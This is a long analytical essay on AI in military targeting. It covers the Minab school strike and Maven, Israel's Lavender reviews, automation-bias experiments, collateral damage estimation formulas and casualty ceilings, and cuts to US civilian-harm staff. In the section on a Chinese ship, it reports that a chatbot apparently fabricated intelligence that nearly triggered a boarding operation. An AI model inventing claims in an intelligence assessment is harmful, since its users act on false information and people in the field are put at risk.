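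That argument holds only if someone gives the software recent pictures or internet access and tells it to look for reasons not to strike. Software that ranks database entries by military importance will rank a wrong entry along with the rest.

In September, Bloomberg reported more causes from the unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. Using Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

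The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The database entry became wrong when the school separated from the base, by early 2016 at the latest. Project Maven only began in 2017, so AI did not create the error, and no public evidence shows that Maven or Claude singled out the school. Klare writes that the site was on an "AI-generated target list", but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The inquiry reportedly adds a reason why nobody removed the building from the list. If staff believed that Maven was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, and Maven helped create a pace at which few could have checked it. Equally hurried staff using the same database without AI might have made the same mistake, though their target list would probably have been shorter.

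Palantir rejected the blame, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would disqualify the target, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The addition suggests that the check some staff assumed was in place was technically possible, though it does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

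The inquiry remains secret, though its findings reached CENTCOM in April. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that the military had never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources considered this unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the inquiry was taking longer because the failures went back years. The senators demanded the full report by 20 July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterms. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

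In response, some targeting experts want software to automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, The Decoder reports. This could well have worked in Minab, where the school was in public listings. But if CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software had produced warnings about old data before the strike, and commanders bypassed them to save time. A new alert would be just as easy to bypass unless it blocked the strike until an analyst had looked at a recent picture and signed for what it showed.

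## What human reviewers check, and why they defer to the software

An analyst who approves a target may have spent an hour on the file or only glanced at a name and a score. A taxi driver in Gaza City, for example, might be on the list because he bought a militant's old phone. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to check the underlying intelligence. The intercepted calls would show that the voice changed on the day of the sale, but a summary might say only that the phone's owner has spoken to eleven known operatives.

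The reviewer also needs to know why the score is high. If three features from one phone account for most of it, he knows to check that phone's data. Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who sees only their output can't tell a strong case from a weak one. He then needs evidence that doesn't come from the phone, such as drone footage of the potential target's working day, and enough time to study it. He must also be free to answer "no" or "I can't tell", even when his superiors want more targets.

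### The 20-second check

The Israeli officers who spoke to Abraham described a minimal review of junior suspects. B., the senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a recording of the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list had to be a mistake, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no female members. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, the army still estimated the expected harm to civilians.

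| What a reviewer needs | What the officers described | The military's reply to the Guardian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying intelligence | No duty to look at it | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Reasons for the score | No duty to check them | Denies that software predicts who is a terrorist |
| Independent evidence | Only the target's sex | A database cross-references several sources |
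| Time | About 20 seconds, according to B. | Not mentioned |
| Freedom to refuse | Officers had to treat the output much like an order | Not mentioned |

Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, although other sources agreed that they had to check only the target's sex. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. This doesn't rule out B.'s account, since commanders who accept a 10 percent error rate may well accept a very short check.

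Opinio Juris suggests that Lavender could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts did the independent checks that the IDF says its directives require.

### How long a proper review would take

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which one officer could complete in six weeks by working five hours every day. At one hour each, the review would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 years for one person working 40 hours a week without holidays. To finish in six weeks, the army would need about 110 analysts working eight hours every day. That is a large team, especially if they all need good Arabic, but it is feasible for a large intelligence service.

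B.'s workload suggests that lack of time was not the whole problem. Even 90 names a day, at 20 seconds each, take only half an hour. He may have had other work, but another source gave a different reason, saying that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The army could have reviewed fewer people more carefully but apparently chose not to.

Reviewers have much less time if the targets appear during the fighting. Ten teams working round the clock have a total of 14,400 minutes in a day, so if they review 1,000 targets, each target gets about 14 minutes. That may be enough to compare two satellite pictures if both are already on the screen, but it probably isn't enough to order a new picture and find out who uses the building. An armed force can review fixed sites, such as the school in Minab, before the war.

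### Why reviewers defer

It can seem reasonable for a reviewer to trust the software over his own judgement. Suppose the software lists 100 people as fighters, of whom 90 are fighters and 10 are civilians, and the reviewer's independent judgement is right 80 percent of the time. He will correctly doubt 8 of the civilians, but he will also doubt 18 of the fighters. The software is therefore right about 18 of the 26 people he doubts, or 69 percent.

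A reviewer who asks whether he or the software is more likely to be right will side with the software every time, and the army may bomb the eight civilians he had spotted. But the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a 31 percent chance that the targeted man is a civilian is a great deal of doubt.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Researchers divide the resulting errors into *omission*, when people fail to act because the software gave no alert, and *commission*, when they act on its wrong advice. Approving the taxi driver because of his score would be an error of commission. The American staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab may have made an error of omission.

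Better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Consistent with this, B. said that officers checked for mistakes at first, and that the quick check became the protocol once they saw that Lavender was right most of the time.

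Reviewers may also defer because their superiors want them to. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the deference results from decisions higher up rather than an individual operator's bias. Training the operator to be more sceptical would then do little good. RUSI thinks the hurried reviews in Gaza probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue.

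Some officers were glad to hand over the decision. B. had lost people on 7 October, as had everyone around him, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He said the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. A grieving soldier may be a bad judge of who is a militant, which is a good argument for a second opinion. But B. checked the target's sex, which could not establish whether the target was a militant.

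### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have tried to measure how readily people defer to a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

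In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent initially to 54 percent after a disagreement. In the second, conducted online with 423 people, they reversed 67 percent of such answers, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is below chance. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance hardly mattered, since a machine that showed its answer only as text changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

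These figures are alarming, but the participants could not look at the marked pictures again, so the robot's opinion was the only new information they had. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not set out to model how the military identifies targets. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to a confident colleague just as often.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used both AI and human advisers in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The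 advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of cases. This share includes cases where the advice matched their first answer, so it can't be compared directly with the results from Holbrook's robot. People changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Reliance on AI peaked among people with a moderate background in it, then levelled off among those with the most.

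The best evidence on future officers comes from May 2025, when Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

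Those rates understate the problem because they include trials where the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians when the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' rate was still less than half the civilians', but they failed to catch about one wrong recommendation in twelve in a task where they could see the right answer.

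Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the civilians identified 52 percent, which is close to chance. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it.

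The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true. But the analysts using Lavender reportedly knew that a check had found it 90 percent accurate, and a figure like that may lead people to stop reviewing its output even if the check was poor.

People seem warier of machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, reports that several participants doubted a computer's grasp of right and wrong, and that none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But people don't always notice how much advice has influenced them. A reviewer with a list of suspects may also think he is only checking a fact, whether a man belongs to Hamas, and not feel that he is making a moral decision.

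### From the laboratory to a war

These percentages don't apply directly to Gaza or Iran. A real analyst may be able to open the file, replay a call or ask a colleague, and should then be harder to mislead than a volunteer who saw a picture for less than a second. Professional training may also help, as it seems to have helped the cadets.

Other differences probably make deference more common in war. The advice in Holbrook's experiments was random, while software that is right nine times out of ten gives its users far fewer reasons to be suspicious. A cadet filling in a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus risks nothing by disagreeing with a computer. An officer whose superiors are demanding targets may be punished for disagreeing, and if he mistakes a fighter for a civilian, that fighter may kill the officer's comrades. In both settings, people may never find out whether they were right.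 Holbrook and colleagues deliberately withheld this from participants, and a reviewer of air strikes seldom learns who died.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the subjects were students. The experiments make it very plausible that tired officers with little evidence of their own will approve bad recommendations, but can't show how often this happens.

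Distrusting software can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Teaching reviewers only to doubt the software could therefore replace one kind of mistake with another.

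### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war on Iran, American officials stopped an operation based on a false AI-assisted report. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises it. US intelligence indicated that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept it. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Barrientos writes in *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship* that aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error.

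Barrientos writes that the chatbot fabricated the report, while The Straits Times attributes the mistake to the analyst. Both may be right, if the chatbot invented something and the analyst passed it on. Either way, whatever checks came before aircraft took off failed to stop the false claim.

The ship probably got far more attention than most targets do. Everyone involved must have understood what boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake could mean, and they had one report to check, not thousands. Boarding the ship, as planned, would also have let the forces inspect the cargo before doing anything worse, whereas nobody gets to inspect the taxi driver's home before an air force bombs it.

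### Designing a better review

The experiments above compared advisers, not review procedures, so much of the case for particular remedies rests on reasoning. But Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025), who found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. Showing a reviewer a few reasons beside the score may therefore raise his confidence without leading him to check more carefully.

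An army could hide the score until the reviewer has examined the evidence and recorded an opinion. That opinion should then stand, because Holbrook's participants also gave their opinions first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. If the reviewer doubts a name that the software scores highly, the file should go to a colleague who sees neither the score nor the first opinion.

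In the example of the 100 names, suppose this colleague is also right 80 percent of the time, makes independent mistakes, and receives the 26 doubtful files. If the army removes only the people both reviewers doubt, the list goes from 90 fighters and 10 civilians to about 86 and 4. Removing everyone the first reviewer doubts would leave 72 fighters and 2 civilians. An army that takes the presumption of civilian status seriously would have to explain why it didn't remove everyone the first reviewer doubted.

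Requiring a second source could prevent many mistakes. If two sources each wrongly implicate one civilian in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will implicate the same civilian only once in a hundred. If both depend on the taxi driver's phone, the rate stays at one in ten. For many junior fighters there may be no second source, and the army could not attack them. One of Abraham's sources objected that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and was willing to accept mistaken attacks and civilian deaths instead.

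Planted errors would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. An army could add the files of known civilians to a reviewer's queue, with a technical block to keep them from reaching a pilot. Three planted files among 60 names a day would give 60 test results for each reviewer after 20 working days. The planted files would need to resemble real mistakes, such as those caused by second-hand phones and shared names. B.'s check would have caught all the planted files of women but none of the men's. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert, since they would know that some names in the queue were wrong.

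Limits on how many names a reviewer handles each day are easy to write but do little on their own. Even a limit of 16 names a shift, which leaves half an hour for each, would not have stopped B. from spending only 20 seconds per name. The limit has to come with a rule about what the reviewer must examine. Commanders would also want an exception for urgent cases, such as a crew about to fire a rocket, and under pressure they would be tempted to call every case urgent.

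An army can also count how often its reviewers reject a name. If a list of 1,000 names is 90 percent correct, a good review should remove about 100 of them. If the reviewers remove only 10, at least 90 people who don't belong on the list remain on it, even if the directives require independent examination. The public does not know how many of Lavender's names Israeli analysts rejected.

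## How civilian deaths are estimated before a strike

After reviewers approve a target, staff must estimate how many civilians the attack will harm. The best public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for the whole US military that the Pentagon has since released. Its successor is classified, according to Defense Daily.

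### The American method

The instruction sets out five questions. Have staff positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many casualties should the commander expect? Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

If a rocket truck is parked beside a bakery, an analyst draws a circle around the truck using a *collateral effects radius*, taken from tables based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The first circle is crude because it uses one radius for almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal. If the circle contained no homes, shops or other civilian objects, the analyst could record a "low" estimate and stop. Because the bakery is inside, the analyst repeats the analysis for particular weapons, through up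 to five levels in total.

The radius includes an allowance for the bomb missing its target. Suppose 90 percent of bombs of a certain type land within 3 metres of the aim point, and 90 percent of the time the truck is within 4 metres of its recorded position. The method combines the two errors as √(3² + 4²), which is 5 metres, and adds this to the reach of the explosion. In the first three levels, a person standing in the open at the edge of the circle has just under a 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded, so someone just outside it is still at some risk.

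The analyst then looks for ways to reduce the danger. A delayed fuse makes the bomb explode underground or inside a building, where the soil or walls absorb many of the fragments. A bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but more to people in the open. Most fragments fly forwards, so the pilot can approach from a direction that keeps the bakery out of their path. The analyst can also move the aim point to the far side of the truck, or account for a wall that shields the bakery. Some of these measures make the attack less likely to destroy the rockets.

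If the bakery is still within the circle, the analyst estimates the casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table of typical densities for each kind of building by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. For people outdoors it is 1.

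Suppose the bakery has 2,000 square feet of floor, all in the outer half of the circle, and the table lists 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day and one at night. The daytime estimate is 2 × 20 × 0.25, or 10 casualties. The nighttime estimate is 0.5, which the analyst rounds up to 1.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the estimate not be presented as a precise "casualty count". The table it relies on reflects how people in a region usually behave, so it cannot show how many people are in a particular building on the day of a strike. Analysts who have watched the building may use their own count, but only while they keep watching. The method also leaves out unpredictable passers-by, malfunctioning bombs, and secondary explosions. The last of these matters a great deal when the target is a truck full of rockets.

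Old images make the estimate less certain, so an analyst with no image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the extra risk. An earlier version of the guidance, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), set the limit at 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Commands must also keep a *no-strike list* of places such as schools and hospitals. They store it in MIDB, the ageing database that held the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

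### A ceiling decides who approves the strike

Commanders compare the estimate with a *civilian casualty ceiling*, which the US military calls the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The president or the defence secretary sets it for each operation, and if they don't, regional commanders may set their own. With a ceiling of 5, only the night attack on the truck is within the limit, so the analyst marks the file "Night attack only". If the estimate exceeds the ceiling at every hour, the request goes to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision.

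The ceiling on estimated civilian deaths determines who may approve a strike, but it cannot show whether the strike is proportionate, because it is set without regard to what the attacker gains. If the target is a single junior gunman and the estimate is four civilian deaths, an officer with a ceiling of five can approve the attack, but four deaths may still be excessive for so small a gain. If the target is a missile about to hit a city, twelve deaths may be proportionate, even though the same officer would have to ask a superior.

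An army can set higher ceilings on expected civilian deaths for more important targets. This makes the ceilings a rough guide to proportionality, but not a substitute for judging each attack. Abraham's 2024 report on Lavender quotes Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said that the ceiling was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Defense Daily reports that Lloyd Austin, who led CENTCOM for part of that campaign, was known for giving field commanders flexibility when a ceiling blocked a strike.

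The Pentagon removed the ceiling on expected civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon says it routinely updates its estimation process, which it considers rigorous. However, officers may come to see a ceiling as an allowance to use up.

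### When the software miscounts the people inside

Without the floor areas and tables, the core of the estimate is a short sum:

expected deaths = people present × chance that each is killed

Suppose 30 people are sheltering in the cellar of a block of flats, some of them from other streets. The block has 40 registered residents, and software estimates that three-quarters of them have fled, leaving 10 people inside. If the planned bomb would kill each person inside with a probability of 60 percent, the forecast based on those 10 people is 6 deaths.

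| | Software's assumption | Actual situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People present | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of death for each | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 18 |
| With a ceiling of 15 | The officer may approve | A higher commander must decide |

The forecast is too low by a factor of three because the software miscounted the people, so a better model of the bomb would not correct it. The 60 percent figure is a simplification, since the American method would use a factor of 1 or 0.25.

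Even the correct forecast of 18 deaths is an average. If the bomb either brings down the whole building or leaves it standing, there may be a 60 percent chance that all 30 people die and a 40 percent chance that nobody does. A commander who sees only the number 18 would not know that the most likely result is 30 deaths.

### Estimating occupancy from phones in Gaza

In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army checked how many people were in a house before bombing it. After October 2023, they said, it relied on software to estimate the number for most homes of junior suspects. If the army believed half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the program counted five people in a house with ten registered residents. One source said the estimate had no connection with who was actually there, and recalled that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families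 were hiding in it together.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a later New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes much the same method. It found that the military often estimated the risk to civilians using what a summary carried by Nukta calls a "crude statistical model", based mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood. Earlier campaigns had more often relied on watching the particular building.

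Phone use is a poor measure of how many people are in an area during a war. Families may have no electricity to charge their phones, the network may fail, and small children have no phones. If a power cut reduces phone traffic in a district to a quarter of its usual level, software that treats the drop as people leaving will wrongly count three-quarters of the residents as gone.

The estimate for a single block can be wrong even if the total for the neighbourhood is right. Suppose four blocks normally have 40 residents each, and 40 of the 160 people remain. The software assumes 10 in each block, which is correct on average. But people under bombardment have good reason to gather where there is shelter. If 30 of the 40 are in the one block with a cellar, the estimate for that block is again too low by a factor of three.

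### How many civilians Israeli officers could risk

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, Kingsley reports. The order covered thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that had not been priorities before. Officers could now attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when the militants were alone outside, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The Times found that the limit had rarely reached ten in earlier wars.

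The military allowed officers to kill more than 100 civilians when targeting some senior leaders. The Times, as quoted by Common Dreams, called this "an extraordinary threshold for a contemporary Western military". Abraham's sources had given similar figures eight months earlier, including 15 or 20 civilians for a junior suspect. B., the senior officer, said the army knew that a strike on one battalion commander would kill more than 100 civilians.

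The reported ceiling of 20 is better supported than most of what is publicly known about Lavender. The two investigations may have shared some sources, but the Times also spoke to more than 25 people who had helped select or check targets. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* adds that, according to the Times, the army struck targets with less intelligence than in previous conflicts. Together, a higher ceiling and weaker estimates let officers approve more strikes on their own while knowing less about who will die in them.

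A limit on how many civilians each strike may endanger does not limit the total. An order of 8 October allowed each day's strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians combined, a limit that 25 strikes would reach if each used the full allowance of 20. The Times reported that the military dropped this daily limit two days later.

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. These death tolls are consistent with the account of looser rules, but they don't show how many deaths officers had forecast. The strikes may have killed about as many people as the software predicted in some cases and many more in others.

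The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that it assesses the expected harm for each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. The proportionality test it described to the Guardian does not directly contradict the reported ceilings, because an army can apply such a test and still let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to kill 20 people.

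### "Where's Daddy?"

The army used tracking software to find junior suspects by alerting officers when a man entered his family's house. According to Abraham's sources, one such program was called "Where's Daddy?" The officers said a home was easier to locate than a fighter on the move. But a man's wife and children are also most likely to be home in the evening, so the method tends to find him when more civilians are present.

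The alert could also be out of date by the time of the strike. If a man came home at eight and left at eleven, a bomb dropped at two would kill his family and neighbours but not him. Three of Abraham's sources said they had witnessed the bombing of a home where the target turned out to be absent. The Times found that the military sometimes attacked several hours after last locating the target. A second check just before the strike would prevent some of these deaths, though it would take analysts' time and require a drone or another sensor.

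The forecast also depends on the choice of bomb, which affects how many people are endangered. Abraham's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because it did not want to use expensive ones on unimportant people. Suppose each person endangered has a 60 percent chance of death. The forecast would be 3.6 deaths for a small guided bomb that endangers only the 6 people in and around one flat, compared with 18 for a bomb that endangers all 30 people in the building.

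A US intelligence assessment found that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided, CNN reported in December 2023. The Israeli military told the Guardian that its pilots and aircraft systems deliver such bombs with a high level of precision. Even if they do, a large bomb that hits the intended house can still collapse it on everyone inside.

### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

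On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed part of the Jabaliya refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander who Israel said had helped plan the 7 October attack. The strike killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars.

In April 2025, Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer reported in The New York Times how Israel had located Biari. Intelligence officers believed he was hiding in the tunnels under Gaza but could not find him. Engineers from Unit 8200 added AI to an older audio tool, which analysed his phone calls and gave an approximate position. The air force then attacked the area. The military said it was still investigating the strike and declined to discuss particular technologies.

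An approximate position seriously complicates the estimate. If staff know the target's location only to within 100 metres, they have to count civilians across a much larger area than for the truck by the bakery, and they may need several bombs to be confident of killing the target. AI helped find Biari, but sparing the people around him might have required a more precise location.

The Israeli military said at the time that tunnels had collapsed under the bombing and brought down buildings above them. If so, the death toll also depended on tunnel collapse, which ordinary blast tables do not cover. An inquiry would need the forecast of deaths that officers had before the strike to determine whether they accepted more than 100 deaths in advance or relied on an estimate that was far too low.

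### Errors that the estimate does not count

The estimate excludes the target on the assumption that he is a fighter. If he is instead the taxi driver with the second-hand phone, at home with his wife and three children, the estimate is four civilians, although five are present.

If an army attacks 1,000 people from a target list that is 90 percent correct, and every strike kills its target, it kills 100 civilians who were mistaken for fighters and so are not in any estimate of civilian deaths. If the army also expects six other deaths in each strike, about 600 more people die in the strikes on those 100 civilians. The estimates include these 600 deaths, but commanders accepted them in order to kill fighters who were not there.

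According to a footnote in the American instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Better modelling of blast and fragments would not have prevented those incidents.

The estimate also doesn't show how old its information is. A forecast of 6 deaths looks the same on the screen whether somebody counted the residents an hour ago or a program inferred their number from last week's phone traffic. An officer who knows how the program works may distrust the forecast, but one who sees only the number and has thirty other strikes to review probably won't.

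An average can hide this uncertainty. Suppose the software estimates that the block is equally likely to hold 10 or 30 people. The average is 20 people, or 12 expected deaths, which is below the ceiling of 15. But if 30 people are there, the forecast should be 18, which is above the ceiling. A display that showed "6 or 18 deaths, last checked nine days ago" would give the officer a reason to send a drone to check again.

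### The case for better models

Estimates made by hand may be no more accurate than those made by software. An analyst using a printed table of population densities also guesses how many people are inside a building, and takes longer. Software can combine recent images, traffic and heat readings, and compare dozens of bombs and angles of attack in the time an analyst needs to assess one.

In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, US Air Force officer Thorne (2020) argues that using AI to predict civilian harm would make attacks more ethical. Thorne starts from the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that soldiers must minimise the evil they can foresee, and expects AI to let them foresee more of it. Better models could reveal indirect harm that planners now miss, such as when a strike on a power line also stops the pumps that supply a hospital with water. Thorne wants a human analyst to work with the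 software, and acknowledges that this combination creates risks.

Commanders who can foresee more civilian harm also have a greater duty to take precautions against it. If software can show within a minute that a school is in session, a commander can no longer claim that finding out was not feasible. But this protects civilians only if someone changes the attack in response, and an army can also use the faster estimates to approve more strikes.

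Defense Daily reports another argument for improving the American model, which is that it may overestimate civilian deaths in some situations and underestimate them in others. Overestimates would lead commanders to hold back from attacks for no good reason, while recalibrating the model would correct any underestimates. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, whose writers have served in military operations, defends the safeguards that American forces already use, though it concedes that experience can bias people on either side of this debate.

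To recalibrate its model, an army has to compare forecasts with results. Suppose its forecasts for 200 strikes add up to 400 civilian deaths, and investigators later find that the strikes killed 1,200 civilians. The army could multiply similar forecasts by three, which would raise the forecast for the block of flats from 6 deaths to 18. It would then need to find out why the model was wrong, because a single multiplier would be too high for empty buildings and too low for crowded ones.

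Estimates of civilian deaths made before a strike cannot be checked if nobody counts the dead afterward. The New York Times found that Israel routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes in Gaza.

Researchers have also tried to model the whole judgement of proportionality. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an hour in which a person and an AI system plan a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospital data links. For the first half hour, the two learn from each other, trust grows, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm stays slightly positive. Then high uncertainty causes trust to collapse, the AI loses its authority, and the balance turns sharply negative.

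The simulation is a set of equations with chosen values and contains no data from a real operation. Part of the result comes from an odd assumption that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. In reality, disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to an attacker whether a person or an AI recommends it. The exercise shows how easily a proportionality score can depend on a modelling choice that a commander would never see.

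### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

Somebody has to gather the facts that an estimate needs, such as who lives near a target and where people shelter. From 2022 the Pentagon had a programme for this, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) traces the programme to a series of disasters. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than an hour and killed 42 people. In March 2017, a strike in Mosul led to a building collapse that killed more than 100 people sheltering inside. In August 2021, a missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

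Work on reform began during Donald Trump's first term, and Congress required a policy in 2019. According to CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in conflict, the Pentagon published that policy in 2023, the year Congress also wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Around 200 people worked on the programme. They advised regional commands, mapped where civilians lived and moved, and updated the no-strike lists. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. After an attack, staff helped work out what had gone wrong and pass on the lessons.

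Critics thought the law of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders too slow or timid. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who took office in January 2025, considered the programme "woke" and wanted "maximum lethality". Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that by March, officials had told staff that the policy office and the Center would close.

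Senior commanders disagreed with Hegseth about the civilian-protection programme. He asked them to choose between cutting 65 percent of its staff, keeping only a small central office, and abolishing it. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commands chose the first option to save as much as they could, and two rejected all three. CENTCOM warned in a memo that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". But the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant and wanted to end it.

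By the start of the war on Iran, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. CENTCOM had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it was left with one. ProPublica had earlier put the original team at ten and reported that the command had refilled "a handful" of posts for the war. The whole programme had cost an estimated $80 million a year.

The Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the Center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. An assistant could help nine people read files faster, but without the old records they will find it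 harder to check its conclusions or compare past forecasts with actual deaths.

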